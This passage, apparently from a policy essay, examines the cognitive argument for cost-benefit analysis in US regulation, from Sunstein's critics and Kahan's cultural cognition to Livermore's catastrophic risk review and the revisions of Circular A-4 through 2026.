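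In *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, Välilä (2024) replies that these figures don't measure errors in cost-benefit analysis. The data cover construction costs and the number of users in the first year. A proper analysis would also include maintenance, effects on people who don't use the project, and changes in demand over its whole life. Planners need forecasts of costs and users whether or not anyone does a cost-benefit analysis, so the errors don't show that the method made decisions worse.

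Välilä, who works at the European Investment Bank, also points out that a disappointing project may still be worthwhile. If the bridge's expected benefits were $20 million a year, they would be worth about $259 million even after the shortfall, well above the actual cost. He simulated 1,000 projects with average errors, and 87.5% of them had benefits above their costs. That percentage depends on his assumption that first-year benefits would be between 10% and 50% of construction costs, so it isn't an estimate of how many real projects succeed. A project at the top of that range would be expected to pay for itself in two years. But he does show that optimism matters most when the decision is close.

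Välilä agrees that cost-benefit analysis suffers from cognitive biases and deliberate distortion, and objects only to this way of measuring them. That agreement may matter more to the cognitive argument than the size of the errors. An analyst who wants a bridge built has a reason to exaggerate its benefits, just as an agency that wants a rule adopted does.

It is less clear that forecasts for regulations err in the same direction. The Office of Management and Budget compared estimates made before and after 47 rules took effect. Agencies overestimated benefits much more often than they underestimated them, and overestimated costs slightly more often than not. The errors for individual rules could be very large. The 1987 formaldehyde standard delivered at most a tenth of its predicted benefits for half the predicted cost, while a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes cost a twentieth of what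 EPA had expected. Hahn and Tetlock warn that the 47 rules weren't a random sample and that small changes to the list can reverse the overall conclusion.

Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, surveyed the same office's reports and found suitable retrospective analyses for only five rules, all on vehicle safety. Agencies therefore seldom learn whether their estimates were right.

### Do the analyses change decisions?

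An accurate analysis won't correct anything if the agency has already made up its mind. The clearest example of an analysis that did change a decision is the one on leaded petrol. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to eliminate the limits on lead. According to Christopher DeMuth, who was in charge of reviewing the regulation, an excellent analysis persuaded everyone that lead was much more harmful than they had thought, and the government tightened the limits instead.

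The final analysis estimated costs of less than $2 billion. The largest benefit, at more than $18 billion, came from lower blood pressure in adults. Few people probably associated car exhaust with high blood pressure, so the analysis seems to have found a harm that the availability heuristic would miss. The analysis also improved the design of the rule by estimating that letting refiners save permits for later use would cut costs by another $200 million.

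Hahn and Tetlock looked for a similar effect across regulation as a whole and found little evidence of one. They cite a statistical study by Scott Farrow (2000) of 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. After allowing for other factors, Farrow found that the rules the government rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones it adopted. Final rules were no more cost-effective than proposed ones, and cost-effectiveness did not improve over time. This weakens the impression from Morrall's table that officials were reliably stopping the worst proposals.

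People who worked on the rules were more positive. Richard Morgenstern (1997) asked economists about twelve environmental rules they had helped to analyse, and all said the analysis had improved the rule. They reported lower costs in all twelve cases and greater benefits in five. These economists were judging their own work, but they could also see changes that wouldn't appear in Farrow's data. Some added that the analysis had settled details, such as how strict a limit should be, but hadn't led anyone to consider a completely different solution. If public alarm determines which problem an agency takes up, adjusting the limit at the end won't do much to correct its priorities.

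Of the 600 rules OIRA reviewed in 2006, it accepted 69% with changes and 27% without. These figures don't show whether the changes improved the rules, and agencies still adopt rules whose costs exceed their benefits by the agencies' own estimates. Hahn and Tetlock looked at 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial benefits and costs stated in dollars, and found that 14 probably had costs above their benefits. Some of those 14 may have had important unquantified benefits or been required by statute.

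Poor analysis is one reason for the weak effect. Hahn and Tetlock cite a checklist of 76 items that a good analysis might contain. US environmental analyses included an average of 30.0 of these items before the end of 1990 and 30.5 afterwards. For *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, nine researchers scored the analyses for major rules proposed that year. The average quality was somewhat better than in earlier studies, but still not high, and quality varied widely.

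Hahn and Tetlock nevertheless support the requirement. They argue that it may deter agencies from proposing bad rules, an effect that most statistics would miss. Deterrence could help explain Farrow's results, because if agencies dropped their most wasteful ideas early, the remaining proposals would look fairly similar. But the same results would appear if analysis had no effect at all. Their stronger argument is that analysis is cheap. They estimate that analysing and reviewing 100 major rules costs about $72 million a year, while stopping the 14 failing rules would have saved about $250 million a year. By this reasoning, analysis can be worth doing even if it changes only a few decisions. However, none of these studies separates changes that corrected a mistaken fear from changes that only made a rule cheaper.

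### Correcting the analysts

If analysts are biased too, the procedure they follow may matter as much as the analysis. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, and Zhoudan Xie apply the idea of nudging to regulators. They argue that institutions can strengthen or counteract officials' biases, and that governments should design institutions with this in mind. For example, an agency that has spent two years on a draft will probably look for evidence that supports the draft, so outside criticism should be more useful before the draft exists.

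Flyvbjerg and Bester would correct each forecast using the record of similar past projects, have independent auditors check it, and make forecasters bear some of the consequences of being wrong. Banuri and colleagues suggest appointing a team to argue against major decisions. Hahn and Tetlock raise the possibility of prediction markets. Traders would buy one contract that pays out according to a policy's net benefits if the government adopts it, and another that pays out if it doesn't. The difference between the two prices would estimate the policy's effect, and traders would lose money if they were wrong.

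Cooper and Kovacic want to reward regulators for outcomes instead of outputs, so a safety agency might earn credit for fewer injuries rather than more rules. This should work best for common harms, where results appear quickly. It would do little when a rule is meant to prevent one death a century, like the formaldehyde proposal in Morrall's table, because the official responsible will retire long before anyone can tell whether the estimate was right.

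## Are the public's fears mistakes, or judgments of value?

Better procedures can help analysts estimate deaths correctly, but they can't establish that deaths are the right thing to count. The main philosophical objection to the cognitive argument is that people who rank dangers differently from the experts may care about something the experts leave out. If so, they haven't made an error, and using cost-benefit analysis to overrule them just replaces their values with other ones.

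### Slovic's rival rationality

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study of lethal events, later asked what people mean when they call something risky. In results he summarised in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Only the experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. The public ranked nuclear power first even though their estimate of the deaths it caused in a typical year was one of the lowest on the list.

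Other features of the hazards mattered more to ordinary people, who thought a danger was worse if they dreaded it, couldn't control it, hadn't agreed to it, or bore the risk while somebody else got the benefit. Slovic concluded that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts do and that their concerns are legitimate. This view is known as "rival rationality" because it holds that the public and the experts can both reason well and still disagree.

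Sunstein accepts that some of these concerns are reasonable, but he thinks much of the disagreement is about facts. The nuclear results give him some support, because people who expected few deaths in a typical year expected an enormous number in a disastrous one. The likelihood of a reactor accident and the number of people it could kill are questions of fact. Someone who gets them wrong has made a mistake, even if their fear also reflects a dislike of imposed risks.

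Sunstein also doubts that "voluntary" and "controllable" are fixed properties of a danger. Plane passengers choose to fly, and people who breathe the smog in Los Angeles could in principle live elsewhere. The real differences are in how much people know about a risk and how hard it is for them to avoid it, and an analyst can investigate both. Where a difference in values remains, he would add it to the analysis, for example by counting a slow and painful death as worse than a sudden one.

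An analyst can account for a concern about the deaths themselves by raising the value of preventing them. This works less well for a complaint about how a company or government reached its decision. People who object that a firm put a waste dump near their homes without asking them think they should have had a say, not that each resulting death is 50% worse than an ordinary one. Raising the figure for benefits doesn't give them a say.

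### Risk and cultural loyalty

*Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* by Kahan, Slovic, Braman and colleagues, goes further than Slovic had. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, had previewed their criticism in a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*. The post labels Sunstein's view the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh the costs and benefits of a danger but do it badly. Kahan and colleagues think that people mostly judge whether an activity fits their picture of a good society, instead of weighing its costs and benefits, and then adopt factual beliefs to match. Kahan and colleagues call this cultural cognition.

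The theory of cultural cognition borrows from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, and places people on two scales. One runs from people who favour firm social ranks to egalitarians, and the other from individualists to people who want communities to solve problems together. Someone who values both rank and individual enterprise will tend to see a call to regulate factories as an attack on business leaders and markets, and so tend to believe that factories are safe. An egalitarian who blames industry for inequality will tend to believe that factories are dangerous.

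Cultural cognition explains a pattern that the availability heuristic doesn't explain well. In figures Pew published in 2016, 79% of liberal Democrats in the United States accepted that human activity was warming the planet, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. People who rejected this were also more likely to think nuclear power was safe and to oppose gun control, although the three dangers have little in common. The people who doubt climate science are closer to scientists on nuclear power, whereas if one side simply relied more on mental shortcuts, it should disagree with scientists about everything.

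Kahan and other colleagues (2017) also ran the skin cream experiment that Banuri and colleagues used on development officials. In Kahan's version, the political table was about gun control and crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately, whatever their politics. With the gun control table, skill with numbers helped a lot when the right answer suited a person's politics, but very little when it didn't. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about what the gun control table showed than the least numerate ones did.

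This weakens the hope that careful thought will bring the public into line with the experts. But it doesn't show that the resulting beliefs are values, because the table had a right answer and the people who missed it were wrong about what the numbers showed.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006). According to the rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, his main point was that cultural cognition largely results from limited rationality, so the beliefs it produces deserve no more respect than other biased beliefs. This fits his earlier work with Kuran. If people learn about dangers from friends who share their outlook, egalitarians and individualists will remember different disasters.

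In their rejoinder, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that worldviews affect experts' assessments of risk as well as the public's, and that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing what the public thinks. But they concede that they overstated their position if they seemed to say that a democracy must respect every culturally grounded belief, however misguided.

The main remaining question is whether people would still demand a policy after learning that they were wrong about the danger. Kahan and colleagues expect that people often would, because they would see their cultural commitments as reason enough. It isn't clear that this helps their case. Suppose an egalitarian wants to ban a factory's emissions because she believes they cause cancer. If she learned that they were harmless and still wanted the ban, she would need another reason for stopping people's work, and dislike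 of industry is a poor one. An individualist who accepted that the emissions were killing the neighbours and still opposed any control would be even harder to defend. The more difficult disputes are between people who agree on the facts but disagree about how much a company should pay to prevent a few deaths. An analyst has no special authority to settle those disputes, but that would be true even if the theory of cultural cognition were false.

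The link between a danger and a worldview can also be accidental. Global warming did not divide Americans very much in the early 1990s. The vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, apparently became a cultural issue only after its manufacturer made a series of mistakes. Many risks never become cultural issues. Only 37% of US adults told Pew in 2015 that genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists, but Americans don't divide along cultural lines over it. On subjects like this, people who know more science are more likely to agree with the scientists, whatever their worldview. Sunstein's theory fits these cases better than Kahan's does.

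Kahan and colleagues also suggest what might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, one that would support cost-benefit analysis even if nobody had any cognitive biases. If disputes about risk are really fights over whose way of life the law will endorse, officials who talk only about deaths and dollars may keep those fights out of the law. Kahan says in his blog post that economic arguments quietly do this in many areas of law. The idea resembles Sunstein's hope that people with different values could agree on a method. But it depends partly on concealing what people are arguing about, which is one of critics' main objections to cost-benefit analysis.

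### Christiansen's two arguments

The philosopher Andreas Christiansen (2018), in *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, accepts that people make cognitive errors and asks which parts of cost-benefit analysis those errors justify. He concludes that Sunstein has run two arguments together. One is an argument for estimating a policy's effects:

1. People have false beliefs about the size of risks and overlook some of the costs of controlling them.
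2. These are errors whatever a person values.
3. Estimating a policy's effects, including its costs, corrects them.

Christiansen thinks this argument is sound. People need to know whether a chemical kills five people or 5,000, however much or little they mind industrial pollution. The third premise is true of what officials can learn from a good analysis, but there is much less evidence that they act on what they learn.

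The other argument is for putting all the effects into money:

1. Without a common money value, governments spend widely different amounts to save a life in different settings.
2. Spending such different amounts is a cognitive error.
3. Using one value for every life would remove the differences.

The tables of cost per life saved support the first premise, even after Heinzerling's corrections. The third premise follows arithmetically if agencies apply the value consistently. Christiansen rejects the second premise. He considers two reasons for calling the differences an error and finds that neither works.

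One criticism of spending heavily to reduce the risks the public fears is that it is instrumentally irrational, meaning that it is a bad way for a government to achieve its own goals. Suppose a government spends $100 million to prevent one death from a chemical, when it could prevent deaths on the roads for $1 million each. Moving the money to the roads would save 99 more people. If the government only wants to save as many lives as possible, the spending on the chemical is irrational in this sense. But the government may also want to stop companies from endangering people without their consent, and making roads safer doesn't serve that goal.

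The other reason is that governments should treat like cases alike. This principle applies only if the cases are alike in every way that matters. People disagree about whether consent matters, so the principle can't settle the question.

Christiansen's objection is convincing for differences between kinds of risk, but not for differences within one kind. Sunstein's students in Chicago in effect valued a life nearly four times as highly for the smaller arsenic risk as for the larger one. Both risks involved the same cancer from the same water, so a special concern about consent or dread can't explain the gap.

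Some differences in cost per life saved between kinds of risk are also too large for anybody's values to explain. In Morrall's table, the formaldehyde proposal cost 720,000 times as much per life saved as safer steering columns. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio, so it is good evidence that somebody made a mistake, though the mistake may be in Morrall's estimates. Morrall calculated these figures without putting a money value on life, and an agency can look for similar anomalies in the same way.

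Chang and colleagues found that people give more weight to information presented as numbers. This is a good reason to state the number of deaths prevented. It may also be another cognitive reason to convert that number into dollars, but a weaker one, because the experiments compared numbers with words and pictures, and a count of deaths is already a number.

Most of the case for money values therefore has to come from ethics. In a 2013 article on the value of a statistical life, Sunstein defends government's use of willingness to pay by appealing to people's welfare and autonomy. He recommends that regulators generally rely on cost-benefit analysis and adjust it for welfare or fairness only in compelling cases, because effects on welfare and fairness are hard to measure directly.

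Other philosophers reject the ethics of cost-benefit analysis. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, John Broome criticises EPA for valuing lives in its 2023 climate estimates by what people would pay, without adjusting for how rich they are. EPA justified this by arguing that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, an argument Broome says economists discredited 70 years ago. He argues that nobody can avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Broome may be wrong, but someone who agrees with him hasn't made a cognitive error.

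### Two risks of equal size

Suppose a million people climb mountains and ten of them die each year, and another million live near a factory whose fumes also kill ten a year. Everyone in both groups faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Preventing the deaths in either group would cost $150 million a year, counting the climbers' lost pleasure as a cost. If each death prevented is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $100 million a year, so neither programme is worth its cost.

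A voter wants to control the factory and leave the climbers alone. She knows these figures and isn't thinking of a vivid accident. She believes that the factory has no right to endanger people who get nothing in return, and that climbers may take risks for something they love. Her reasoning has none of Sunstein's six problems. Using a single value for every life would make her seem inconsistent, but she is applying the same principle to both cases.

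Sunstein could accommodate her by valuing deaths from the factory at $20 million each. The benefit of controlling it would rise to $200 million, and the programme would pass. But an analyst would first have to decide that an imposed death counts double, and couldn't get that figure from research on cognitive errors.

Wage studies can't supply a value for the risk to the factory's neighbours either, because workers who accept riskier jobs get higher pay in exchange. Using a wage-based value for the neighbours assumes that this compensation makes no difference. A survey could ask the neighbours directly, but some people protest against such questions by answering zero or naming an absurdly large sum. Researchers usually discard these answers, which excludes the people who object most strongly to the method.

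Sunstein's point about facts applies to slightly different versions of the example. If the voter thinks the factory kills 1,000 people a year, she is wrong and might change her mind if corrected. If most of the neighbours knew about the fumes and moved there anyway because the houses were cheap, it is less clear that the risk was imposed on them. Many objections that sound like pure value judgments depend partly on facts like these, which an analysis can check.

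### Who decides what an informed public would want?

At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Biden complained that it was presumptuous to assume Americans would change their cultural values if they knew the results of a cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein answers in *Laws of Fear* that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". On this view, a government is obliged to respond only to the demands people would make if they were properly informed.

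The principle is attractive but difficult to apply. A person might want to ban a chemical because she overestimates the risk, or because she cares a lot about even a small one, and we can't tell which from the demand alone. Finding out that people are misinformed is also much easier than finding out what they would want if they weren't. Cost-benefit analysts guess at this by combining scientists' estimates of the risk with values inferred from wages or surveys. In the case of the voter and the factory, the standard version of the analysis would give the wrong answer.

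The principle also doesn't settle what to do when scientists are unsure. Amy Sinden, in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004), takes an example from Sunstein's own study of EPA's limit on arsenic in drinking water. Reasonable people could put the benefits as low as $13 million, far below the costs, or as high as $3.4 billion, far above them. Since neither figure is a mistake, somebody has to decide how much precaution the uncertain evidence justifies, and experts have no more authority than voters to make that decision.

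Sinden argues that cost-benefit analysis hides value judgments behind numbers that only economists can follow, and helps whoever can afford the economist with the best credentials. She prefers standards that Congress has often used, such as requiring companies to reduce pollution as far as feasible. Where ecological damage would be irreversible, she thinks absolute limits may be better, because they help a scattered public against wealthy companies.

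Sinden's alternatives have problems too. A feasibility standard led to the expensive workplace health rules in Morrall's table, and she admits that nearly every legal standard leaves room for argument. Sunstein's study also shows that an analyst can be open about uncertainty. Readers need to see the full range, from $13 million to $3.4 billion, rather than a single total in the middle, to know that the science doesn't settle the question.

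Agencies could also inform some members of the public and then ask for their views. Kahan and colleagues favour forms of discussion that let people take in unwelcome facts without feeling that their way of life is under attack. Experiments by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues (2007) suggest that reducing this defensiveness can bring opponents closer on policy. Panel members who had heard the evidence about the factory could say how much consent mattered to them, which a wage study can't show. But agencies couldn't convene a panel for every rule, and the members might hide their doubts from one another, as the residents of Love Canal did in Kuran and Sunstein's example.

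### Counting without a common price

The last premise of the cognitive argument was that correcting these errors is desirable on any reasonable view of what regulation is for. That remains plausible for false estimates, overlooked costs and harmful side effects. We can reject Breyer's sewage rules, which would have killed more people than they saved, without putting a dollar value on a life. Similarly, comparing the explosions with the pollutant gives a voter a strong reason to start with the pollutant, but it doesn't show that either programme is worth $100 million.

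The part of the argument that still holds therefore supports a more limited requirement. An agency would have to estimate the deaths, illnesses and costs, say who would bear them, and publish the cost per life saved. It could spend more to prevent a risk imposed on people than one they chose, if it explained why. Clinton's order, with its looser standard, is fairly close to this. A strict rule that the benefits in dollars must exceed the costs needs a further argument from welfare or efficiency, and the cognitive argument was supposed to make that further argument unnecessary.

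The limited requirement would also be easier to evade. An official who has given in to a panic could say that the public especially values avoiding this kind of death, and a reviewer would find that hard to disprove.

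## Does cost-benefit review draw attention to neglected dangers or only restrain action?

Sunstein claims that cost-benefit analysis both blocks rules that respond to exaggerated fears and prompts action on dangers that people overlook. White House review routinely blocks such rules, but it seldom prompts action on overlooked dangers, because the analysis normally begins only after an agency has decided to act.

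### No proposal, no analysis

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, traces the problem to the order of events. An agency picks a problem, drafts a rule, estimates its effects and sends the draft to OIRA. OIRA may suggest changes that would raise the net benefits, but these are usually minor, and it doesn't consider whether the agency should have worked on something else. Clinton's order does tell agencies to consider not regulating, but they consider that option as an alternative to a rule they have already drafted. Without a draft, they don't have to estimate the costs of doing nothing.

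Suppose an agency responds to public alarm by drafting a rule against the explosions in the earlier example. Its analysis shows a net loss of $90 million a year, and OIRA returns the rule, as Sunstein would want. But the pollutant still kills 50 people a year, and nothing in the review procedure directs anyone's attention to it, even though the country would gain $400 million a year by removing it.

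The courts treat action and inaction differently too. A company that dislikes a new rule can challenge the evidence, the reasoning or the procedure. People harmed by the absence of a rule can ask a judge to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but they have to prove so much that Livermore thinks this power has almost no practical effect. They can also petition for a rule and sue if the agency refuses. Judges usually defer to the refusal, but these suits sometimes succeed. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which established EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, began with a petition the agency had rejected. Even then, judges don't ask whether an agency could do more good by working on a different problem.

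Sunstein's best example, leaded petrol, fits this pattern. The analysis led the Reagan administration to reverse its existing plan to scrap the limits on lead. That is a success for Sunstein's theory, but it doesn't show that review can get a neglected danger onto the agenda.

### Would a brake be enough?

Livermore considers the view that agencies are always looking for more to regulate influential but a caricature. If it were accurate, the system would still work well. Agencies would propose a rule for every danger within their powers, including the dull ones, and OIRA would only have to stop the rules that did more harm than good.

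The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek bigger budgets and wider powers for salary and prestige. Livermore replies that a bigger budget doesn't raise an official's pay the way profits raise an executive's, and that it brings more hearings and controversy. Other economists point out that established companies may want regulation that keeps competitors out. But companies also lobby to escape regulation altogether, and the people who bear the resulting harm are usually less organised. Some officials do pursue their agency's mission too single-mindedly, as Breyer complained, but others have little interest in it, and a few of Trump's first-term appointees seem to have wanted to shrink the agencies they ran.

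An agency that wants to act has to collect data, answer public comments, get through review and then defend itself in court, where it may lose after years of work. But presidents with ambitious programmes push agencies to act, as do scandals like the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. Livermore concludes that whether agencies do too much depends on the subject and the moment. He bases this on agencies' incentives and doesn't measure how often they do too little.

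An agency can do too much about some dangers and too little about others. At the waste dump Breyer describes, the government spent millions on a tiny additional gain in safety, yet EPA regulated very few toxic water pollutants until environmental groups sued. Cost-benefit review that only restrained action would have saved money at the dump but would not have led EPA to regulate more pollutants.

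Current US policy is nevertheless based on the idea that government regulates too much. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), the executive order behind the ten-for-one rule, opens by calling federal regulation an "ever-expanding morass".

### Why catastrophes stay off the agenda

Livermore thinks review that only restrains action is least adequate for catastrophic risks. He thinks an agency is far more likely to raise the risk of catastrophe by failing to act than by adopting a bad rule. He believes that some measures against pandemics, asteroid strikes, advanced AI and other dangers would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test today, and that the government is neglecting them. He gives no calculations to support this, so his explanation of why officials would neglect such measures is stronger than his claim that many good ones exist.

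One reason is that many catastrophic risks don't fall within any single agency's legal responsibilities. Before Covid-19, public health experts knew that a severe pandemic was possible, and earlier coronavirus outbreaks had given ample warning. But Congress had not made one competent agency responsible for preparing, and authority over the response was split among cities, states and several parts of the federal government. Livermore found in 2022 that for AI and bioengineering, it was hard even to say which agency should start thinking about the risk.

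Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, adds that about a third of agency rules carry out explicit instructions from Congress, and most of the rest are routine updates to older rules. A danger that no statute or existing rule covers therefore has few ways onto an agency's agenda. The 1993 order requires annual planning meetings, but Phillips-Robins reports that they have little practical effect.

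Elections give politicians little reason to fill the gap. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote in the United States. Terms in office are also short compared with the time over which these risks add up. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of happening each year. The chance is negligible over a president's four-year term but about 5% over 50,000 years.

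Livermore's psychological reasons are less decisive than the legal and political ones. People may treat a very small probability as zero, as some did in the insurance experiments. They may also avoid thinking about nuclear war because it is upsetting and they feel helpless, or play down a danger because they dislike the remedy, such as closer government supervision of new technology. But Livermore concedes that psychology can also have the opposite effect. People tend to overestimate dangers they dread or can easily imagine, and films have made some catastrophes very easy to imagine. The legal and political reasons would keep catastrophes off the agenda even if every official judged probabilities perfectly.

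### How agencies choose what to work on

Agencies may overlook dangers partly because Congress designed them to concentrate on particular subjects. In *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government*, Carpenter (2025) argues that Congress gains expertise but gives up breadth when it delegates a subject to an agency. Political scientists have found that Congress's priorities track the public's fairly closely over time. An agency instead concentrates on the issues Congress has assigned to it, and tends to rely on a limited set of methods and people.

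Agencies' agendas are narrow partly because agencies specialise, and nobody expects an agriculture department to worry about telecommunications. But lobbying narrows the agenda further. Regulated companies, especially the largest, supply most of the comments on proposed rules and hold most of the private meetings with officials. Officials who spend their days with bankers or drug company executives may also come to share their view of problems.

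Carpenter's most relevant example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Before it, financial regulators were receptive to arguments for innovation, and their models left out what Eric Posner, a legal scholar, and Glen Weyl, an economist, call the statistical cost of a financial crisis. The regulators had plenty of expertise and data, but because of this omission they could have analysed individual rules competently and still missed the largest danger in their field.

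Carpenter admits that he selected cases of apparent failure, and in a draft he called the essay preliminary and speculative. He also accepts that Congress may want a specialised agency to be narrow. The insulation that Breyer valued protects officials from the public's unfounded fears, but if Carpenter is right, it may also keep out warnings from anyone not already involved in the discussion. Carpenter suggests bringing consumer representatives into agencies, giving Congress more expert staff, or letting agencies' powers expire unless Congress renews them. These remedies would let in more outside concerns, presumably including some unfounded fears.

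### Prompt letters and the Obama review

OIRA has occasionally tried to prompt agencies to act. John Graham, who ran it under George W. Bush, began sending agencies public "prompt letters" asking them to take up particular problems, and sent about a dozen. In one, he asked the highway safety agency to look at off-centre car collisions, and in another he asked the workplace safety agency to consider the benefits of requiring defibrillators. Livermore thinks the most successful was probably the one urging the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels showing the trans-fat content of food.

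Trans fat is a good example of a dull hazard because it contributes to ordinary heart attacks that nobody can trace to a particular food. The letter shows that OIRA can speed up action on such a hazard. But the FDA was already considering the labels, so even here OIRA was promoting an existing idea. The letters also didn't always favour regulation. In one, Graham encouraged agencies to reconsider several dozen rules that OIRA thought too costly.

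Sunstein organised a larger effort when he ran OIRA. Obama ordered agencies to search their existing rules for ones they should change, expand or repeal. They found several hundred possible reforms, with expected net savings of billions of dollars. Unlike the prompt letters, this search was systematic, but it covered only existing rules, so it would not have found a danger that no agency had ever regulated.

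Livermore judges both efforts useful but not overwhelming. They may have drawn staff away from more valuable work, and both served a political purpose. Bush wanted to avoid looking too hostile to regulation, and Obama wanted to answer the charge that his agencies regulated too much. OIRA can therefore draw attention to neglected dangers, but it has done so mainly when a president had another reason to want it to.

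### A regular search for catastrophic risks

Livermore's proposal, also called Catastrophic Risk Review, would make the search regular. A president would order it, and OIRA would run it with a group from several agencies. They would ask the public to suggest risks and remedies, compare the remedies' costs and benefits, and send recommendations to whoever could act on them. They might propose a new law to Congress, research funding to a science agency, or a rule to a regulator. After working through the backlog, the group would repeat the review from time to time.

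Livermore's proposal resembles the central group that Breyer wanted, but with a narrower subject and less power. Livermore insists on net benefits as the test because he thinks a precautionary approach would not seem to fit OIRA's role. He also wants Congress to pay for more staff, since OIRA is already overstretched.

Phillips-Robins would have agencies do more of the work. Each agency with a relevant risk would send OIRA an annual plan containing experts' estimates of the risk's probability and size, the uncertainties, and proposals for reducing the risk. Agencies would also keep a register of such risks. They could not dismiss one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold, a rule aimed at one form of probability neglect.

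Either plan would give officials a reason to examine a danger before anyone had proposed a rule, but would not force them to act on it. A president who disliked the results could end the process. Asking the public for suggestions would let availability entrepreneurs promote their favourite fears, although officials would then have to compare those fears with other risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a more modest precedent, already requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a detailed assessment of catastrophic and existential risks.

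### Circular A-4 from 2003 to 2026

Even a danger that reaches the agenda may get little weight if the instructions for analysing it, set out in Circular A-4, are unsuitable. Under the 2003 version, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) describes it, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5.20 today at that version's 3% discount rate and about 12 cents at its 7% rate. Phillips-Robins wanted to add an explicit discussion of catastrophic risk, with a written justification alongside the figures whenever a decision depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

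The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023. It gave more attention to effects abroad and told analysts to choose a period long enough to cover all the important effects "likely to result from regulation". A footnote encouraged them to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft also suggested break-even analysis when nobody could say how much a rule would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

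The Institute for Law & AI, which also published Livermore's and Phillips-Robins's essays, thought this too weak. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) object to the word "likely". A catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening isn't likely in the ordinary sense, so an analyst could leave it out. They wanted the circular to include such risks explicitly and to set a minimum period for every analysis, partly because people often underestimate rare disasters. They think guidance should correct this bias in analysts as well as in the public.

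They also proposed fully analysing any rule that might affect catastrophic risk, even if its expected economic effect was small, and using a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. The usual argument for discounting is that money saved today can grow, but an extinct species cannot be recovered by investing money. They suggested that publishing the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may be irreversible too. In a footnote, they acknowledged Sunstein and Arden Rowell's objection that a zero rate can sometimes lead governments to postpone protective programmes.

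Winter and colleagues praise Britain for including catastrophic risk in its discount rate, but this example is less helpful to their case. The British formula adds the chance of a catastrophe to the rate because a disaster might wipe out a project's future benefits, so a greater danger makes those benefits count for less. This is sensible when the government is deciding whether to build a bridge, but it would be perverse for a policy whose purpose is to prevent the disaster.

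The budget office issued the final version of Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), it was to apply to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. A later version of the paper reports that the final circular kept the recommendation to take a global view and set a default discount rate of 2%. At that rate, preventing $100 of damage in a century is worth about $14 today, more than 100 times its value at 7%. The lower rate could therefore give distant catastrophes much more weight in cost-benefit analysis.

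On 31 January 2025, the White House ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 one. Trump also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records. Robinson (2025) notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the administration had not yet withdrawn the similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, so the government had newer guidance for its own programmes than for its regulations.

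In late 2026, the main rules are therefore Clinton's 1993 order, the 2003 circular and the requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one. The government still requires the analysis, and EPA still produces it, as in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) on oil and gas production. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports updating the circular, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

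These rules make cost-benefit review a stronger check on new regulation but a weaker one on repeals. Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that OIRA issued a memorandum in October 2025 on speeding up its review of deregulatory actions. Agencies need no analysis to repeal rules they consider plainly unlawful. The lead limits survived because somebody analysed a proposal to remove them. If officials had been able to skip that analysis by calling the limits plainly unlawful, they might never have learned how much harm lead was doing.

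### Deaths without a dollar value

Analysis can also hide a danger, as it did when EPA decided in January 2026 to stop putting a money value on better health when it sets air pollution limits. Deaths from dirty air are hard to picture because they look like ordinary heart and lung disease. For decades, analysts had drawn attention to them by estimating their number and adding their value to the total.

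In the earlier example, a rule against the pollutant has a net gain of $400 million a year. If the agency puts no dollar value on the 50 deaths, the only dollar figure left is the $100 million cost. Officials could still read about the deaths elsewhere in the document, but quantification fixation might lead them to give the deaths less weight than the cost.

EPA complained that the estimates were too uncertain. That is a good reason to publish a range, as Sunstein did for arsenic, but a poor reason to leave the value out, since EPA still counts costs that are also uncertain. Farber (2026) argues more broadly in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that Trump's agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

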